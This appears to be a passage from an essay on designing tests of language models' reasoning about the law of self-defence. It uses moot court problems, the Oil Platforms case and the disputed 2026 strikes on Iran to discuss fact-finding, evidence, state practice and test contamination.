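| an armed attack must already have occurred | whether Iran was legally responsible for earlier armed attacks on Israel or the United States, and whether force was still necessary to answer them in 2026 |
| a state may also stop an imminent attack, under the strict *Caroline* test | what Iran was about to do in late February 2026, which Israel describes and the United States does not rely on |
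| a state may act earlier against a very grave threat | how close Iran was to a weapon, what it meant to do with one, and whether talks could have stopped it |
| a state in an ongoing armed conflict needs no new justification | who began the conflict, whether the force was lawful self-defence at the start, and whether the conflict ended in June 2025 |

ILSA could write "no", "very likely not" and "plausibly" in its key because the Problem had settled the facts. Here every row ends in a factual question that the governments answer differently, so two graders who agree on the theory may still disagree about the result.

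A model also has to sort Iran's attacks by date before it applies any theory, much as it had to notice whether the submarine Ibra fired before or after Rukaruku sank its supply ship. The White House (2026) told Congress on 2 March that Iranian missiles were attacking American forces, and Waltz and Sa'ar both mention Iranian attacks after the war had begun. Those attacks can't justify the decision to start the war on 28 February.

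### How the dispute differs from Icbam v. Mirva

| | *Icbam v. Mirva* | The strikes on Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The Problem calls the reports of the plant reliable | Israel cites secret intelligence, and Iran rejects it |
| Weapons programme | Icbam admits it and gives a date | Iran denies it |
| NPT | Icbam is not a party | Iran is a party, and its compliance is in dispute |
| Hostilities | No serious fighting for almost four years, then one raid | Missile attacks in 2024, twelve days of war in 2025, and a longer war from February 2026 |
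| Other states | The region votes 14-0 for the strike | States disagree |
| Court | Both states go to the ICJ | No court is likely to hear the case |

A model that used Mirva's best arguments to defend Israel would make mistakes. Mirva's lawyers distinguished Israel's 1981 strike on the grounds that Iraq belonged to the NPT and claimed no weapons programme. Both points are also true of Iran, which is closer to Iraq than to Icbam in these respects. The defence is also harder to make because the United States said in 1981, in a statement Finucane quotes, that the capacity to destroy another state was not in itself a sufficient basis for defensive force.

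The history of violence, by contrast, makes the case for self-defence stronger against Iran than it was against Iraq. The United States also said in 1981 that there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack on Israel. But Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024, although the two sides disagree about who provoked whom.

The governments' use of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, shows how much evidence a lawyer must weigh when the facts are not stipulated. Sa'ar wrote that the agency's Board of Governors had found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Iravani wrote that the latest report by the agency's Director General documented no diversion of nuclear material and no weapons programme. A careful lawyer would read both documents and treat the two questions separately, since a state can obstruct inspectors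 without building a bomb. The 1985 Problem replaces this evidence with one sentence about "reliable reports" and a letter from Icbam.

The real dispute also lacks a court to decide it. Icbam and Mirva appear before the ICJ because the competition requires it. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court could hear Iran's claim only because a 1955 friendship treaty between Iran and the United States gave it jurisdiction, much like the 1947 treaty in the 2018 Problem. The United States announced its withdrawal from the 1955 treaty in 2018, and neither it nor Israel accepts the Court's jurisdiction in general. The UN General Assembly could still ask the Court for an advisory opinion, but the opinion would not be binding. Evaluators may therefore never have a judgment to use as an answer key.

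### The missile and the mine

In *Oil Platforms*, a court did examine the evidence for an armed attack. The case arose from the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, when both sides attacked shipping in the Gulf. The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in two operations and defended each as a response to an Iranian attack.

The first attack was a missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag, in October 1987. The United States argued that Iran had fired it from the Faw peninsula, Iraqi territory that Iranian forces then occupied. It offered satellite pictures of missile sites there and the testimony of Kuwaiti officers. The Court found these gaps:

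- The pictures were not clear enough to prove that Iran had working launch sites on the peninsula.
- The officer who described the missile's path had seen it in flight but had not seen the launch, and he gave his statement ten years later.
- The statement existed in English and Arabic, and only the English text gave the direction of flight.
- There was no direct evidence of what type of missile it was.

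Iran suggested that Iraq might have fired the missile. The Court did not have to decide which country had fired it, because the United States had to prove that it was the victim of an armed attack by Iran. If the evidence fell short, the United States' plea failed.

In the second attack, a mine damaged an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, in April 1988. The evidence was better this time, because divers found other mines in the same area whose serial numbers matched those of Iranian mines, including some from an Iranian vessel that American forces had caught laying mines. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", partly because Iraq was also laying mines in the Gulf.

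Both findings depend on judging how well each piece of evidence supports a claim. A matching serial number is good evidence of who made a mine but weaker evidence of who put it in the water. Models need the same skill to analyze the strikes on Iran. Sa'ar's letter to the Council refers to reliable intelligence but includes none. Under the standard in *Oil Platforms*, a court would ask Israel to produce that intelligence or prove the threat in some other way.

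Moot court problems on force usually remove the task of proving who carried out an attack. In the 2018 Problem, both states agree that Rukaruku's missiles sank the Covfefe. An evaluator could easily restore the task by replacing the agreed paragraph with a short annex of invented evidence, such as a blurred photograph, a late witness statement and some serial numbers from mines. In a second version, only one state has ever laid mines in that sea. This makes the serial numbers much stronger evidence, so the model should be more confident that this state was responsible. The evaluator should not reuse the real evidence from the Oil Platforms case unchanged, because the Court's assessment of it has been public since 2003.

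### What other states said

The reactions of other states matter legally because customary law develops from what states do and what they accept as law. A lawyer who claims that states now tolerate strikes on nuclear sites therefore has to find out what they said about earlier strikes.

Reactions to Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 are hard to classify. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, writing in Just Security, describe the first responses as mixed. The United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Saudi Arabia condemned the attack, while the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reports that several Security Council members called the attack a clear violation of the Charter on the day it happened. A state can affirm Israel's right of self-defence without accepting that this attack was a lawful exercise of it, so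 a model that counts every such statement as approval will overstate support for the attack.

The Security Council's own action can also mislead. On 11 March 2026, it adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, which concerns Iran's missile and drone attacks on Gulf states. AP's *UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the Council demanded an end to these attacks. This does not settle whether the strikes on Iran were lawful, because Iran's attacks on Qatar could be unlawful even if Iran had itself been the victim of aggression. The Council's politics also affect its decisions. The United States has a veto and held the presidency that month, so Waltz's letter of 10 March was addressed to an office he held.

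In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, two American law professors, asked models whether particular norms had become customary law. They wanted to know whether a model could identify states that had persistently objected to a rule, and whether it could gather practice from a wider range of countries than lawyers usually consult. They saw them as possible collaborators in this work, but thought the models were prone to giving answers that were inaccurate or missed the question. Newer models have replaced the ones they used, so these results are best read as a record of how earlier models performed.

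Their concern about the range of countries suggests scoring a new test by the share of statements a model finds in each language, as well as by its accuracy. Suppose that 40 states each made one statement about a strike, 20 in English and 20 only in other languages. A model lists 30 statements, of which 24 are real and correctly classified. Its accuracy is 80 percent (24 of 30), but it has found only 60 percent of the statements (24 of 40). If 19 of the 24 are in English, it has found 95 percent of the English statements and 25 percent of the others. A lawyer who relied on its list would mistake the views of some states, mostly those that commented in English, for the views of all.

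The evaluator should also include states that said nothing. Askar and Hamilton ask students what to make of this silence, and whether a political expression of support counts as a legal position. Lawyers disagree on both questions, so the test should check only whether the model reports that these states said nothing.

### Real events as fresh test material

Instead of inventing states, an evaluator could test models on real uses of force that took place after their training cut-off. The strikes on Iran in February 2026, for example, are not in the training data of a model with a January 2026 cut-off. The facts are also as untidy as those a legal adviser would have to handle, with conflicting letters, missing evidence and officials who contradict one another.

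A model tested on the February 2026 strikes may have been trained on a great deal of writing about the same arguments. In June 2025 Israel claimed that an armed conflict was already under way, and Cohen and Shany asked whether the attack was a new war or a new stage of an old one. A model trained on this debate could reuse it almost unchanged for February 2026. It would need new analysis only for the new facts, such as Trump's announcement that the war was over and the talks that the Omani mediators expected to continue.

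The protection is also short-lived. Cohen and Shany note that within hours of the attack of 13 June, Marko Milanovic, another international lawyer, had published his view that the operation was almost certainly illegal. In April 2026, over 100 experts warned in a joint letter that the American strikes violated the Charter, and four other lawyers published a reply the same month. The letter and the reply are both listed in Just Security's *The Iran–Israel–United States Armed Conflict In Focus Syllabus Supplement* (2026), a reading list on the dispute. By the time an evaluator has written questions about the strikes, a model with web search could find a finished opinion for either side.

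Many of the most detailed sources are also partisan, and they stretch the authorities they cite. Iravani wrote that in Resolution 487 the Security Council had condemned attacks on nuclear facilities as violations of the Charter, but the resolution condemned only Israel's 1981 attack. He also wrote that the ICJ had consistently ruled out force against future threats, whereas ILSA told its judges in 2018 that the Court had expressly avoided the question of anticipatory self-defence. Rubinstein makes the same kind of mistake with Egan's speech. News reports also contain errors. In Meletis's English text, Sa'ar calls the 2026 operation "Rising Lion", the name of the 2025 operation.

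These errors are useful to an evaluator because they raise questions with clear answers. A real dispute contains many such questions, even though it has no answer key as a whole. For example, an evaluator can give a model Rubinstein's memorandum and the passage from Egan and ask whether the passage supports the claim. Graders who disagree about whether Epic Fury was lawful can still agree that the passage concerns imminence and does not lift the requirement of necessity.

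The evaluator could also build the file in stages. The model would first write an opinion using only documents dated up to 10 March 2026, then revise it after receiving Rubinstein's April memorandum. A good revision would note that the United States has now disclaimed imminence and that its case depends more heavily on the claim that the conflict never ended. It would not favour the United States more merely because the file now contains more pages supporting its position.

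The countries' names remain a problem, because models may be biased for or against Iran, Israel or the United States. Renaming the states would do little to stop a model with information about this war from recognizing it.

### Why agreed facts may be better

A defender of moot court problems would say that using a real dispute makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a model concludes that the strikes of February 2026 were lawful. It may have relied on the wrong government's account of the nuclear programme, overlooked that the Iranian attacks it cites came after 28 February, misinterpreted Article 51, or been biased towards one of the countries. The conclusion alone doesn't show which of these happened. If the facts are agreed, most of these explanations are ruled out, and a mistake is probably about the law.

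Suppose model A establishes the facts correctly in 90 percent of disputes and applies the law correctly to the facts it has in 70 percent. For model B, the figures are reversed. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, each model gets both parts right in 63 percent of disputes (0.9 × 0.7), so a test on real disputes would rate them equally. A test with agreed facts would give A 70 percent and B 90 percent, correctly ranking B higher on legal reasoning.

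That argument is sound within its limits, but if someone chose Model B because of its 90 percent and then asked it about a real war, it would get the facts wrong in three cases out of ten.

The two tasks can be tested one after the other. First, the model reads the raw documents and writes a statement of facts, marking each fact as agreed, disputed or unknown. The evaluator scores this statement, then replaces it with a corrected version that every model uses for the legal opinion. A model therefore loses points only once for an early mistake about a date. For the strikes on Iran, the first score is still incomplete, because nobody outside a few governments can check what the intelligence showed. The evaluator can still check whether the model reports who claimed what and whether it marks the claims about secret weapons work as disputed.

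A model that marks facts as uncertain can still reach a legal conclusion. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court did not determine who fired the missile, but it rejected the United States' claim of self-defence because a state that claims self-defence must prove the attack. A model fails to apply that rule if it treats an unproved attack as proved or refuses to answer because the facts are uncertain.
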